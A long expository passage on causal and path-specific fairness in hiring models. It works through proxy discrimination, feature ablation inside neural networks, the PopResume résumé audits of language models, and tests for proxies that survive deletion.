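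A direct path can be acceptable even when an indirect one is not, which reverses the usual labels. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, describe an admissions committee that permits the direct use of race for affirmative action but forbids race from influencing decisions through culturally biased test scores.

In US law, "business necessity" means that an employer may use a criterion that the job requires. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, use this idea to arrange fairness criteria along a spectrum. If no routes from group to decision are permitted, the criterion amounts to statistical parity. As more routes are permitted, it approaches predictive parity, which requires a given score to mean the same thing in every group. *Mind the Gap* (2024) adds an intermediate category, weak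 business necessity, in which a route may carry the disparity already present in the predictions, but the step from prediction to decision must not add to it.

In practice, whoever runs the analysis decides which routes are acceptable, within the limits a court or regulator sets. *Fair Enough?* (2023) recommends discussing the variables and their roles before computing any metric. That seems the right order, because an employer who sees the results first can label the variables so that its model passes.

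### The standard fairness model

Drawing a complete causal graph of a hiring process is hard. Plečko and Bareinboim offer a template, the standard fairness model, that asks the analyst only to sort variables into four groups:

- the protected attribute;
- the outcome or decision;
- mediators, which the attribute may affect;
- confounders, which are associated with the attribute but not affected by it.

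The gap between groups splits into a direct effect, an indirect effect through the mediators, and a spurious effect from the confounders. The analyst can separate these effects without specifying how the mediators affect one another.

Whether the ablation meets a criterion can depend on whether a variable is classed as a confounder or a mediator. Plečko and Bareinboim list zip code as a typical confounder, whereas the hiring example treats neighbourhood as a mediator. Under their classification, the one point that neighbourhood still adds to the score after ablation would count as spurious, and a criterion that covers only causal routes would ignore it.

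Their version of the Berkeley case shows how little we can learn from the overall gap in admission rates. In one model, 70 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women apply to science departments, and the rest apply to the arts and humanities. Science departments admit 80 per cent of applicants, the arts and humanities admit 10 per cent, and sex has no other effect on admission. In a second model, the choice of department doesn't affect admission, and the university adds 14 percentage points to men's chances. Both models produce a gap of 14 percentage points.

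A gap of zero can be just as uninformative. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a company where women perform one unit better than men on average, and an executive pays men one unit more than women who perform equally well. Changing an employee's sex would change performance and the executive's bias by equal and opposite amounts, so the salary would stay the same. The pay rule is therefore counterfactually fair, even though it underpays women for their work.

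In the mean-erased hiring score, as in the imagined company's salaries, two opposite effects cancel. Advantaged applicants gain 0.6 points through qualification and lose 0.6 through neighbourhood, so the score fails path-specific fairness if the employer forbids the neighbourhood route. Removing only the neighbourhood effect would bring back a gap of 0.6 points in favour of advantaged applicants, just as paying the company's women fairly would raise their average salary above the men's.

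### Building a predictor around the paths

In one of two early methods that change the predictor, Nabi and Shpitser fit a statistical model while keeping the forbidden effect within a small range. To make a prediction for a new person, they ignore her values on the variables that the constraint affects and average over the values those variables might take in the "fair world" described by the fitted model.

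Nabi and Shpitser tested path-specific fairness on the Adult dataset, which records the incomes of 48,842 people. They treated the direct effect of sex and every path through marital status as unacceptable. In the unconstrained model, changing a woman's sex to male, and her marital status to what it would have been if she were a man, multiplied her odds of a high predicted income by 3.16. Keeping that ratio between 0.95 and 1.05 lowered accuracy from 82 to 72 per cent. Dropping sex from the inputs did not lower accuracy, but it also did not remove discrimination as Nabi and Shpitser define it.

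A second experiment used the COMPAS data on reoffending, with prior convictions as the permitted route. The direct effect of race, measured as an odds ratio, was 1.3, and constraining it reduced accuracy only from 67.8 to 66.4 per cent. Nabi and Shpitser also approximated the commercial COMPAS score and estimated a direct effect of 2.1, although COMPAS does not take race as an input. An effect counts as direct here if it bypasses the recorded mediators, so any influence through family history or social status, which COMPAS uses but their data lack, would count as direct.

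Chiappa and Gillam object that averaging discards too much, since even a variable on a forbidden route contains information about the individual that is unrelated to the group. They instead correct each variable, following the three steps of an ordinary counterfactual but setting the group to a baseline value only along the forbidden links.

In the hiring example, with group 0 as the baseline, this means subtracting 2 from the neighbourhood index of every advantaged applicant. Apart from a constant, the ablated score becomes

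*Q* + 0.5(*R* − 2*A*) = *Q* + 0.5*R* − *A*

This corrected score has a permitted effect of 1 and a forbidden effect of 0, the same as ranking by *Q*. Unlike that ranking, it still gives an applicant a higher score for living in a better neighbourhood than is typical of her group. Computing it requires knowing everyone's group, and the term −*A* is a direct effect of −1 that offsets the +1 coming through neighbourhood. Someone who objects to any direct use of the group will not accept this score, even though the two effects cancel.

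On the Adult data, with the same attributes and the same forbidden routes, Chiappa and Gillam's corrected predictions were 79.4 per cent accurate, against 82.7 per cent for the uncorrected ones. Both figures depend on when training stopped. The method works only if the inferred background causes contain no information about the group, so training penalises any that remains. After 5,000 more training steps, accuracy fell to 74.0 per cent, no better than a trivial classifier. The advantage over Nabi and Shpitser's 72 per cent therefore depends on how much of the group information one insists on removing.

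### Why a feature is not a path

Both of these methods start from a causal route in the world, while feature deletion starts from a quantity inside the network, and such quantities do not correspond one-to-one with routes.

A path is a chain of events in people's lives. For example, someone's group affects where she lives, which affects her score. An internal feature is a step in the calculation that turns her record into the score. A single feature can draw on several paths, as *F* does when it combines the name with the neighbourhood. A path can also reach the score in more than one way, as neighbourhood does in the hiring model, both through *F* and directly.

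Deleting a feature removes exactly the forbidden effect, and leaves the permitted effect intact, if three conditions hold:

1. All forbidden influence passes through the feature. Once the feature has a fixed value, changing the forbidden variables no longer changes the score.
2. No permitted influence passes through the feature.
3. The feature does not change how much the permitted variables count elsewhere. If the network gave more weight to the qualifications of people it took to be advantaged, fixing the feature would change the effect of qualification too.

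The hiring model violates one of the first two conditions whichever way the employer labels neighbourhood.

| Label for neighbourhood | Forbidden effect, before and after deletion | Permitted effect, before and after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 3, then 1 | 1, then 1 |
| Permitted | 1, then 0 | 3, then 2 |

If the route through neighbourhood is forbidden, deleting *F* removes too little, because the score still uses *R* directly. If that route is permitted, the ablated score satisfies path-specific fairness, but the deletion has also removed a point of permitted influence that happened to run through *F*.

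The deletion is exactly right under a third labelling, in which neighbourhood is unacceptable when the network uses it to guess the applicant's group and acceptable when the network uses it for anything else. This view is reasonable, since an employer might think it wrong to infer race from an address but fine to consider the commute. But it distinguishes two uses of one fact inside the model, and no causal graph of applicants' lives contains that distinction. This view is closer to the idea behind disparate treatment than to path-specific fairness.

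Real features are probably messier than *F*. The race unit that Ahsan and Wallace found also responds to cocaine use, which may be medically relevant in a hospital, so deleting the unit could remove permitted influence as well as forbidden influence. Deletion could also leave some forbidden influence in place, because a network may represent a résumé's many cues to race in many places, and a single "race direction" may not include them all.

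Once someone has labelled the variables as permitted or forbidden, an engineer can check the first two conditions without a model of society. For the first, she holds the feature fixed, varies the forbidden parts of the record and checks whether the score changes. For the second, she varies the permitted parts and checks whether the feature changes. If no forbidden variable can change the score, the forbidden effect is zero, whatever structural equations describe society. The hard part is listing the forbidden variables, because a résumé is free text and may contain cues that nobody thought to vary.

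### PopResume

Most audits of language models in hiring insert a name into an existing résumé, which breaks the natural relation between group and qualifications. Yu, Park and Moon (2026) tried to preserve this relation in *PopResume* by building 60,884 artificial résumés for five occupations in three stages.

- They drew the gender, race, age, state and education of employed people aged 18 to 44 from the 2023 American Community Survey.
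- They added years of experience using a model fitted to a long-running household panel, first names from Social Security records by gender and age, and surnames from the 2010 census by race.
- Fixed rules then turned each profile into text, with invented schools and job-specific descriptions.

Four language models scored the résumés as text from 0 to 100. Four models that can read images, including GPT-4o, scored them as pictures, with and without a synthetic photograph. All of these models are now old. Yu and colleagues used the standard fairness model and split the mediators into two groups. The "business necessity" effect passes through education and experience, and the "redlining" effect passes through name and address (here, the state). The size of each effect can depend on which group of mediators changes first, so they averaged over the two orders.

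The 120 cases combine five occupations, three résumé formats, two protected attributes (gender and race) and four models per format. An effect counted as present if its 95 per cent confidence interval excluded zero. The patterns below overlap and do not cover every case.

| Pattern | Cases |
|---|---|
| Direct effect although the résumé states no demographics and has no photograph | 49 of 80 |
| Direct and indirect effects in opposite directions, with no detectable total effect | 6 of 120 |
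| Effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through name and address only | 6 of 120 |
| Effects through both qualifications and name and address | 53 of 120 |

The six cancellations are the real-data counterpart of the mean-erased score. An auditor who looked only at the total effect would have missed them. Cancellation was uncommon in these data, though. The most common pattern across all cases was a mixture of permitted and forbidden influence, which is where deleting one feature is least likely to separate the two.

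The 49 direct effects are harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models infer gender or race from cues such as names and education, then use that inference. This may well describe the calculation inside the models, but influence through a name belongs to the redlining effect by their own definitions. Because the text follows fixed rules based on the listed variables, it should contain little else that could produce a direct effect.

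One possible source is coarse measurement. Yu and colleagues merged variables with many categories into broader groups to stabilise their estimates. If they merged first names in this way, any gender information lost would show up as a direct effect. The 49 cases are good evidence that leaving demographics off a résumé does not remove their influence, but weaker evidence about the route that influence takes. Photographs are a clearer case because they add a cue that is not among the mediators. The direct effect grew noticeably in 8 of 20 comparisons when the résumé included a photograph.

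The data are also limited to the United States, and the rules produce plainer résumés than people write. First names depend only on gender and age, so they carry none of the racial information that real first names do. An interval that includes zero may reflect a noisy estimate rather than a negligible effect. Yu and colleagues have not yet tested whether their method recovers a bias deliberately built into a model, and they describe their sorting of variables as one option among several.

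### Putting the constraint on the population

In *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026) impose the path constraint on a statistical model of the population and leave the network's internals unchanged. Their task is to generate fictional profiles, for example to test an employment service's software. A user might supply a person's age and sex and ask for a story that includes education, employment and salary.

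The system first fits a model to survey data and gets a causal graph from a repository or a language model. The user chooses which effects to remove and which variables to exempt as business necessities. The system then adapts the data in causal order, changing the values that the removed effects had altered while keeping each person's rank among comparable people. Finally, it draws a profile from the adapted population and instructs the language model to write a story with those values.

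These choices apply to routes, as path-specific fairness requires. A user who exempts education allows sex to affect salary through education, including when education affects salary through employment. Any effect of sex on employment that bypasses education stays forbidden, as does the resulting effect on salary. A user who exempts employment must also exempt education to ensure that the data can identify the permitted effects, because sex affects education and education affects employment.

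Okanović and colleagues prove that removing every effect of the protected attribute gives both groups the same distribution of generated values among people with the same background characteristics. They tested this with four open models on three US surveys and one synthetic population. When they removed all three effects (direct, indirect and spurious), the 95 per cent interval for the remaining group gap included zero in all 20 comparisons. When they exempted education in the synthetic population, part of the sex gap in salary remained, as intended.

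Much of this success comes from the design, because the language model only writes up values that the population model has already chosen. The experiments show that four models follow such instructions closely enough that the text still satisfies the constraint. They do not test how those models would judge a real applicant. The guarantee also depends on suitable survey data and a correct causal graph, and the stories may contain stereotypes that the measured variables miss.

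Screening has the opposite problem, because an applicant's record is already complete and includes variables that her group has affected. Okanović and colleagues note that such supplied values must be overwritten unless they already follow the adapted population. In the hiring model, this means lowering the neighbourhood index of advantaged applicants by 2, which gives the corrected score again. Feature deletion doesn't require the survey, the graph or the group labels, but the engineer can't choose which routes it cuts.

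### The cost to a decision-maker's own goals

Nilforoshan and colleagues question whether anyone should want to satisfy these criteria. They imagine a college with a limited number of places. Everyone wants more graduates and is neutral about or in favour of admitting more students from an underrepresented group, though they disagree about how much that should count. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if everyone would prefer another policy within the same limit.

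"Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences" proves that, for almost every distribution of applicants, any admissions policy that satisfies path-specific fairness is dominated, meaning that some other policy would produce both more graduates and a more diverse class. The result also covers counterfactual fairness, which is the special case where all routes from group to decision are forbidden.

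In a simulation of 100,000 applicants, the committee sees only race and test scores, and the fairness criterion forbids the route from race through educational opportunity to the test score. The only policy that satisfies the criterion and fills the places is a lottery that gives every applicant the same chance.

For the applicants with the highest chance of admission, fairness requires that chance to equal the average chance of the records they might have had in the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does, so all of those possible records must have the maximum chance too. If any test score is possible after the change of group, everybody in the other group must therefore have the maximum chance, and the same argument in reverse shows that everybody in the first group must have it too.

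The theorems assume that decision-makers agree on how to rank applicants within each group and on who is worth admitting at all. They also assume that changing someone's group along the forbidden routes changes her value to the college by an amount that varies from person to person. If it instead changed every test score by the same number of points, cut-offs that differed by that number would satisfy the criterion without a lottery. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform shifts to be rare, which is plausible. The lottery result also applies only when the criterion compares people with identical records. It doesn't apply to Nabi and Shpitser's version, which compares broader groups, although the policies that satisfy that version are typically still dominated.

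If the employer cares only about *Q*, the hiring example also falls outside the theorem because the forbidden routes through name and neighbourhood don't affect *Q*. Ranking by *Q* then satisfies path-specific fairness, and no other policy finds better-qualified people. But if neighbourhood predicted job performance beyond what *Q* reveals, forbidding its use would mean interviewing some weaker candidates.

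Mean erasure, however, is dominated even here. Suppose the employer interviews half the pool. The mean-erased score selects equally from both groups, with an average *Q* of 53.35. Taking the most qualified half of each group gives the same mix with an average of 53.69. Slightly lowering the cut-off for the disadvantaged group would then select more of its members than mean erasure does, while keeping the average higher. Taking the top half of each group is also counterfactually fair in the example, so counterfactual fairness does not cause this loss. The loss arises because the mean-erased score relies on an estimate of group membership based on qualification and neighbourhood, while the better policy uses actual membership.

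Nabi and Shpitser had already accepted that fair predictions would be less accurate. In their view, making the most effective use of information from an unfair world is itself discriminatory. Nilforoshan and colleagues would rather include a preference for diversity in the goals and choose the policy with the best expected consequences, though they concede that those consequences are hard to estimate and people's preferences are hard to elicit. Their decision-makers care about who graduates and about the composition of the class but not, for its own sake, about why an applicant was rejected. A rejected applicant who asks whether her address counted against her is asking for that reason.

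## Proxies that survive the deletion

The ablated hiring model scores applicants as *Q* + 0.5*R* + 1, where *R* is the neighbourhood index. The model no longer contains an estimate of an applicant's group, but raising her neighbourhood index by 2 points would still raise her score by 1. This proxy survives because the score uses it directly. Proxies can also survive because the network represents the group in several places, later layers compensate for the deletion, or somebody retrains the model.

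### What makes a variable a proxy

People who call a postcode "a proxy for race" may mean quite different things. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, breaks the accusation into separate claims, including these:

- Capacity: the variable predicts the group.
- Use: changing the variable changes the decision.
- Bottom-line impact: the decisions differ between groups.
- Consequence: the use of the variable produces that difference.
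- Substitution: the model uses the variable because it cannot use the group itself.

A feature's capacity to predict a protected attribute is weak evidence that it is being used as a proxy. A test for the sickle-cell gene predicts race to some degree, but it would be odd to accuse a doctor who uses it to diagnose sickle-cell anaemia of using a proxy for race. This capacity also depends on the model's other inputs. For example, the language someone speaks at home predicts whether they are an immigrant much better once we know which country they live in.

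Kilbertus and colleagues require a proxy to be an effect of group membership, which rules out some natural cases. Tschantz imagines an employer who wants workers with low healthcare costs, so looks for people willing to gather shopping carts. Good health causes both the willingness and the low costs, and neither causes the other. Tschantz concludes that "proxy discrimination" names a cluster of related concerns with no single correct definition. If so, auditors who report finding a proxy, or finding none, should say which claim they tested.

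In the hiring example, neighbourhood satisfies the first four claims. Only training the model both with and without the group can show whether the model substitutes neighbourhood for it. The five claims don't determine whether using neighbourhood is wrong. Tschantz leaves that question to domain experts and democratic processes.

### Unresolved discrimination and proxy discrimination

Kilbertus and colleagues propose one criterion for a sceptical auditor and another for a benevolent one. The sceptic objects to every causal route from group to decision unless it passes through a resolving variable, such as qualification. A decision with any other route shows "unresolved discrimination". The benevolent auditor accepts every route unless it passes through a proxy. A model shows no "proxy discrimination" based on a proxy *P* if setting *P* to any value for everybody gives the same distribution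 of decisions:

*Pr(Ŷ | do(P = p)) = Pr(Ŷ | do(P = p′))*, for all *p* and *p′*

Here *do(P = p)* stands for the intervention that sets *P* to *p*.

The two auditors disagree about variables that nobody has labelled. Suppose the employer has labelled qualification as resolving and the name as a proxy, but has not labelled neighbourhood. Changing everybody's name does not change the ablated scores, so the benevolent auditor passes the model. The sceptic fails it, because group membership affects the score through neighbourhood and nobody has justified that route. If the employer then labels neighbourhood a proxy, the model also fails the benevolent auditor's criterion, because setting *R* to 0 for everybody gives an average score of 51.5 and setting it to 2 gives 52.5.

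Kilbertus and colleagues intervene on the proxy because names are easier to change than race, which nobody can assign in an experiment. Their intervention includes the name's earlier effects on the rest of the résumé, which a paired test misses because it changes only the name on a finished résumé. Suppose earlier employers turned away people with certain names, leaving them with half a year less experience, and the model awards 2 points per year of experience. These people then score 1 point lower because of their names, even if the model never receives the name as an input. To cancel the effect, the model would have to use the name and add the point back. Withholding the name is enough only if the name has had no effect on the other inputs.

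### Proxy use inside a program

Feature ablation has a direct precursor in work on decision trees and other small models. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) treats a trained model as a program and looks for proxies among its intermediate results. It splits the program into a part *p₁* that computes an intermediate value and a remainder *p₂* that uses this value to reach the decision. The intermediate value counts as proxy use if it scores above a chosen threshold on two measures.

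- Association measures how well the value and the group predict each other, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each determines the other).
- Influence is the probability that the decision changes when the value is replaced with that of another person chosen at random:

*influence = Pr[p₂(x, p₁(x)) ≠ p₂(x, p₁(x′))]*, where *x* and *x′* are two random people's records

A proxy must both predict the protected attribute and be predictable from it. A full postcode may predict race, but it isn't a proxy because it can't be predicted from race. Whether the postcode is mostly white can meet both conditions, so that yes-or-no result is the proxy.

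Looking inside the program can reveal discrimination that doesn't show in its decisions. In one example, a bank approves loans for people in mostly white postcodes. To disguise this, it also approves people who have shown little interest in a loan and would probably not accept one. Approval is then unrelated to race, but the program still computes a predictor of race and uses it to decide.

When a human judge finds a proxy use unacceptable, the repair algorithm replaces part of the program with a constant, using the replacement that reduces accuracy least. An engineer who fixes *F* at 0.5 does essentially the same thing. A companion paper, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017), describes the aim as making systems "simulate ignorance" of protected information.

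Datta and colleagues tried the repair on a decision tree that predicted income from the Adult data, with gender left out of the inputs. The tree's first question was about relationship status, whose values include "husband" and "wife". The algorithm kept that question and replaced a later one, about education, with a constant. This made the relationship question much less influential and weakened the association between the tree's output and gender.

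Unlike an engineer who deletes one feature and stops, this algorithm continues until no unacceptable proxy use remains above the thresholds. In the hiring model, it would fix *F*, then check 0.5*R* and refer it to the human judge. But it considers one expression at a time, and Datta and colleagues acknowledge that many proxies with weak influence individually could have a strong influence together. They also leave deep networks to future work.

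Their definition depends on how the program is written. They prove that some such dependence is unavoidable, because no definition based only on inputs and outputs can satisfy four reasonable requirements, one of which is that replacing an input with a perfect predictor of it must not hide proxy use. The internal form also matters for ablation, since two models that no outside audit could tell apart can differ after the deletion. In the hiring model, 2*F* equals *N* + 0.5*R*, so the original score can also be written as *Q* + *R* + *N*. A network that computed it this way would make identical decisions, but its only group feature would be *N*. Fixing *N* at 0.5 would give *Q* + *R* + 0.5, with a gap of 3 points instead of 2.

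### Proxies that feed the score directly

In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018) adapted this definition to linear scores. A component is a sum of the score's terms, with each term included in full, in part or not at all. Its association is its squared correlation with the group, and its influence is its variance divided by the variance of the score. They advise against setting the threshold for either measure much above 0.05.

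| Component in the hiring example | Association | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Original score, 2*F* | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Ablated score, 0.5*R* | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Ablated score, 0.25*Q* + 0.5*R* | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Ablated score, *Q* | 0.02 | 0.77 |

With thresholds of 0.05, the neighbourhood term in the ablated score is a proxy and the qualification term is not. The neighbourhood term plus a quarter of the qualification term is a slightly stronger proxy than the neighbourhood term alone.

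Yeom and colleagues found the same effect on a larger scale when they predicted violent crime in 1,994 American communities from 90 variables, none of which measured race directly. The protected attribute was the difference between the percentages of Black and White residents. The variable most associated with it had an association of 0.73, but a component combining 58 variables had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. Exempting any one variable as justified made little difference because the others could replace it.

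A second model gave the opposite result. Yeom and colleagues built a linear approximation of the score that Chicago police used to estimate people's risk of being involved in a shooting. Once they exempted gang membership, no remaining component had an association with race above 0.033. Deleting one feature is more likely to be enough when one variable accounts for most of the association, as in Chicago. Hiring may be closer to the crime model, since the most common pattern in PopResume combined effects through qualifications with effects through name and address.

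### Group information in several places

Deleting a direction can leave group information behind. An early method for removing gender bias from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, set the component along a gender direction to zero for every word that is not gendered by definition. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) used an algorithm to sort the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased of these words into two clusters, without gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original bias 99.9 per cent of the time before the deletion and 92.5 per cent of the time after it. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

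Gonen and Goldberg warned that a résumé classifier could learn from such associations to prefer men. They tested this only indirectly, by training a nonlinear classifier on some of the biased words to predict the gender bias of others. After the deletion, it was still right 88.9 per cent of the time. This is another case of nonlinear recovery after an erasure. It shows that a classifier can use the remaining information, but not that a hiring model would.

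Sparse autoencoders can also divide one concept among several units. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that one autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B had split the concept "starts with L" into a unit for capital L and a unit for lowercase l. To detect such splits, they trained a classifier on the best *k* units, then added one more. If the classifier's F1 score rose by more than 0.03, they counted the extra unit as part of the concept.

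Absorption is harder to notice. The same research describes a unit that responds to most words beginning with S but not to "short". Training rewards an autoencoder for describing each activation with few active units. Since "short" always begins with S, the autoencoder can use one fewer unit by adding the "starts with S" direction to its unit for "short" and leaving the general unit inactive. The "short" unit pointed along that direction about a fifth as strongly as the general unit but was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

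Deleting the "short" unit had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" direction from the unit, deleting the unit no longer had a significant effect. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

A race unit could fail in the same way. For example, a unit for Howard University might carry the race direction itself while the general race unit stays inactive. Zeroing the general unit would then not change how the model treats Howard graduates. This is an extrapolation from spelling, but it is a good reason to test a deleted unit on many cues. Deleting a direction from the whole activation avoids this problem because it removes the component whichever unit supplies it, which fits with Karvonen and Marks's success on the college-affiliation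 test.

A single feature can also carry information about both the group and the task. In *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020), crowd workers looked at the phrases that activated each of 30 features in small text classifiers and voted on which features to disable. One classifier sorted biographies into surgeons and nurses. Disabling about 11 features reduced the gender difference in false positives from 0.250 to 0.163, and in false negatives from 0.338 to 0.149. The workers had kept features that responded to phrases such as "his surgical expertise", which indicate both gender and occupation. When one annotator disabled every feature involving gendered words, bias fell further, and the classifier's F1 score fell from 0.950 to 0.933.

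On the abusive language task, disabling the features the crowd chose made gender bias worse. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues again found features that mixed gender with the task. The annotator's stricter rule, which disabled 18 of the 30 features, reduced most of the bias measures. But they retrained the last layer after every deletion, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the remaining features from the effect of retraining.

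### Later layers that compensate

A network can partly make up for a deletion without retraining. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. An ablation changes the input to later layers, so their outputs change too.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured how much the rest of a model compensates when they replace the output of a single attention head. Attention heads are the parts of an attention layer that move information between words. Rushing and Nanda compared how much a head directly adds to the model's score for the correct next word with how much that score falls after the replacement. If the head adds 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, other parts of the model have made up 0.3. Compensation occurred in several families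 of models, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, sometimes exceeding the head's direct contribution.

Possibly 30 per cent of the compensation came from normalisation, which rescales each activation by its overall size. Removing a head's output tends to make the activation smaller, so normalisation enlarges what remains. If this enlarged the ablated hiring score by 10 per cent, the weight on neighbourhood would rise from 0.5 to 0.55 and the gap from 2 to 2.2 points. The weight on qualification would also rise by 10 per cent, so the ranking of applicants would stay the same.

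These experiments tested next-word prediction, so applying their results to race or sex is again an inference. Later layers can recreate a difference between groups only if their input still differs between groups. Karvonen and Marks edited every layer, which should also remove a recreated feature if it lies along the deleted direction. Their paired tests used the decisions of the complete edited model, so the gaps they report already include any compensation. An engineer who measured only how much the feature contributed before deletion would miss that compensation.

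### Retraining and omitted-variable bias

After a deletion, an engineer may retrain the model to recover lost accuracy. Suppose she keeps *F* fixed and chooses new weights for *Q* and *R* that reproduce the original scores as closely as possible. Those scores equal *Q* + *R* + *N*, and the best linear fit without *N* is

1.014*Q* + 1.029*R* + constant.

The gap between the groups rises from 2 points to about 3.07, and the model still passes the name-swap test. Most of this rise occurs because neighbourhood regains the 0.5 of weight that it used to have through *F*. The extra 0.014 and 0.029 are omitted-variable bias, which arises when a regression leaves out a variable that is correlated with the ones it keeps. Each remaining weight changes by the weight of the missing variable (here 1) times the coefficient that the remaining variable would have in a regression predicting the missing one.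 If the noise has standard deviation *s*, these coefficients are

*0.25 / (s² + 1.25)* for *Q*, and twice that for *R*.

With *s* = 4, they are 0.014 and 0.029. With *s* = 1, they would be about 0.11 and 0.22, and the gap would be 3.56 points. Qualification and neighbourhood would then restore more than half of the point that the name had contributed to the gap. Real résumés are probably closer to the low-noise case, since Tan and colleagues found that language models could classify ethnicity and gender very accurately without names.

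The outcome of retraining depends on the labels. If the engineer fitted the model to true job performance, and performance depended only on *Q*, the model would give neighbourhood no weight. In the experiments described earlier, the gap in true positive rates grew when Belrose and colleagues refitted a classifier after erasing gender, but accuracy in the worst group improved when Marks and colleagues retrained after deleting gender units. In the biographies Marks and colleagues used for training, profession explained the labels perfectly once the gender units were gone. In the hiring example, the old scores awarded a point for a name. Nothing legitimate explains that point, so retraining on those scores gives part of it to whatever predicts the name.

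Tschantz describes an audit based on omitted-variable bias, in which the auditor trains the model once with the group and once without it. If a variable's weight is larger without the group, the variable is substituting for the group. In the hiring example, the weight on neighbourhood is 1 with the group and 1.029 without it. The test can mislead when two variables are equally good predictors, because some training methods split the weight between them, and each then seems to substitute for the other.

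### Training with the group and averaging it out

Omitted-variable bias can be avoided by including the group during training and removing it afterwards. The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed this in 2011, and actuaries use the same idea in what they call discrimination-free insurance pricing. They fit a model *f* to all the variables, including the group. To score a person with record *x*, they average the model's predictions over the groups, using each group's share of the whole population:

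*h(x) = Pr(A = 0) f(x, 0) + Pr(A = 1) f(x, 1)*

In the hiring example, fitting the old scores to *Q*, *R* and *A* gives *Q* + *R* + *A*, and averaging over the two groups gives *Q* + *R* + 0.5. The gap is 3 points, and neither *Q* nor *R* has absorbed any of the name's effect. Leaving the group out of the fit instead amounts to filling in each person's group with a guess based on their *Q* and *R*.

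Mean ablation gives the same result as this method if the following conditions hold:

1. The model learned its other weights while the group feature was available, and nobody retrains it afterwards.
2. The feature contains the group and nothing else.
3. The output is a linear function of the feature.

The hiring model violates the second condition because *F* also contains neighbourhood. Deleting *F* therefore removes an extra 0.5*R* and leaves a gap of 2 points instead of 3. If the feature had been *N* alone, fixing it at 0.5 would have given exactly *Q* + *R* + 0.5.

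The third condition fails when a model converts scores into probabilities. Suppose an applicant's log-odds of an interview are 0 in one group and 4 in the other, which correspond to probabilities of 50 and 98 per cent. Averaging the two predictions gives 74 per cent, but fixing the feature at its mean gives log-odds of 2, or 88 per cent.

After averaging over the group, neighbourhood keeps the same weight it has in a model that also uses the group. An employer who thinks applicants' addresses should not matter at all would also have to remove *R* or cancel its effect.

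### Cancelling a proxy's influence

A model can keep using a proxy but subtract the part that comes from group membership. Kilbertus and colleagues found that their two criteria require different corrections. To avoid proxy discrimination, the model has to cancel the proxy's influence on its other inputs, which it can do if it receives the proxy. To avoid unresolved discrimination, it has to cancel the influence of group membership itself, but most hiring models don't receive group membership as an input. Such a model may have to drop a variable completely, which also removes that variable's permitted influence.

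A small change to the hiring example shows the loss. Suppose that better-qualified people can afford better neighbourhoods, so that

*R* = 1.5*A* + 0.5(*Q* − 50) + noise.

The groups still differ by 2 points on average in neighbourhood (*R*), and the ablated score still has a gap of 2 points. Of this gap, 1.25 points now come through qualification, including 0.25 that pass from qualification through neighbourhood to the score. The other 0.75 points bypass qualification. A model without access to *A* can remove those 0.75 points only by dropping *R*, which also removes the permitted 0.25. A model with access to *A* can subtract 0.75*A* and keep the full 1.25.

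Applied to the example's original equations, the same method gives *Q* + 0.5*R* − *A*, the corrected score from the discussion of path-specific fairness. This score leaves only the permitted effect of 1 point, but it still depends on the proxy. If an applicant's neighbourhood index were 2 points higher and nothing else about her changed, she would score 1 point more.

The corrected score therefore shows proxy discrimination if neighbourhood is a proxy. The correction does not change whether an applicant's address affects her score.

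The employer would not need group labels if it subtracted *N* instead of *A*, because the name matches the group perfectly in this example. But in a paired test, an advantaged name would then lower an applicant's score by 1 point, so the model would fail the test that deleting *F* had allowed it to pass.

The size of the correction depends on the causal model. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, warns that a classifier designed to be causally fair can be unfair in practice if the assumed causal structure is wrong, for example because of an unmeasured common cause. Suppose group membership causes only half of the 2-point difference in neighbourhood, and the rest comes from a common cause such as region. The right correction would then be 0.5*A*, and subtracting *A* would leave a forbidden effect of −0.5.

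### Tests that would detect a surviving proxy

Several tests can find influence that the name-swap test misses. The table applies them to the ablated score, with an interview cut-off of 52.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Swap the name only | No change |
| Swap the name and raise the neighbourhood index by 2 | Score rises by 1 |
| Give each applicant a random other applicant's neighbourhood | About 21% of interview decisions change |
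| Compare the groups at equal qualification | Gap of 1 point |
| Retrain on the old scores, then compare at equal qualification | Gap of about 2.06 points |

The third test uses the influence measure of Datta and colleagues. Replacing *F* in the original model with another applicant's value would change about 18 per cent of decisions, so neighbourhood influences the edited model slightly more than the deleted feature influenced the original.

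Auditors should change suspected proxies together as well as one at a time, because ten small cues may change a model's output together even if none does alone. They can look for absorption by collecting texts in which the deleted unit was inactive but a separate classifier could detect the group from the activations. A paired test on those texts would show whether another unit had carried the group's influence.

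Comparing the groups at equal qualification doesn't require a list of proxies, so it can reveal proxies that nobody thought to change. But it requires group labels and a trustworthy measure of qualification, and it misses proxies whose effects cancel. The corrected score, for example, has no gap between the groups at equal qualification, but it changes whenever an auditor changes the neighbourhood index.

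## Disparate impact law applied to an edited model

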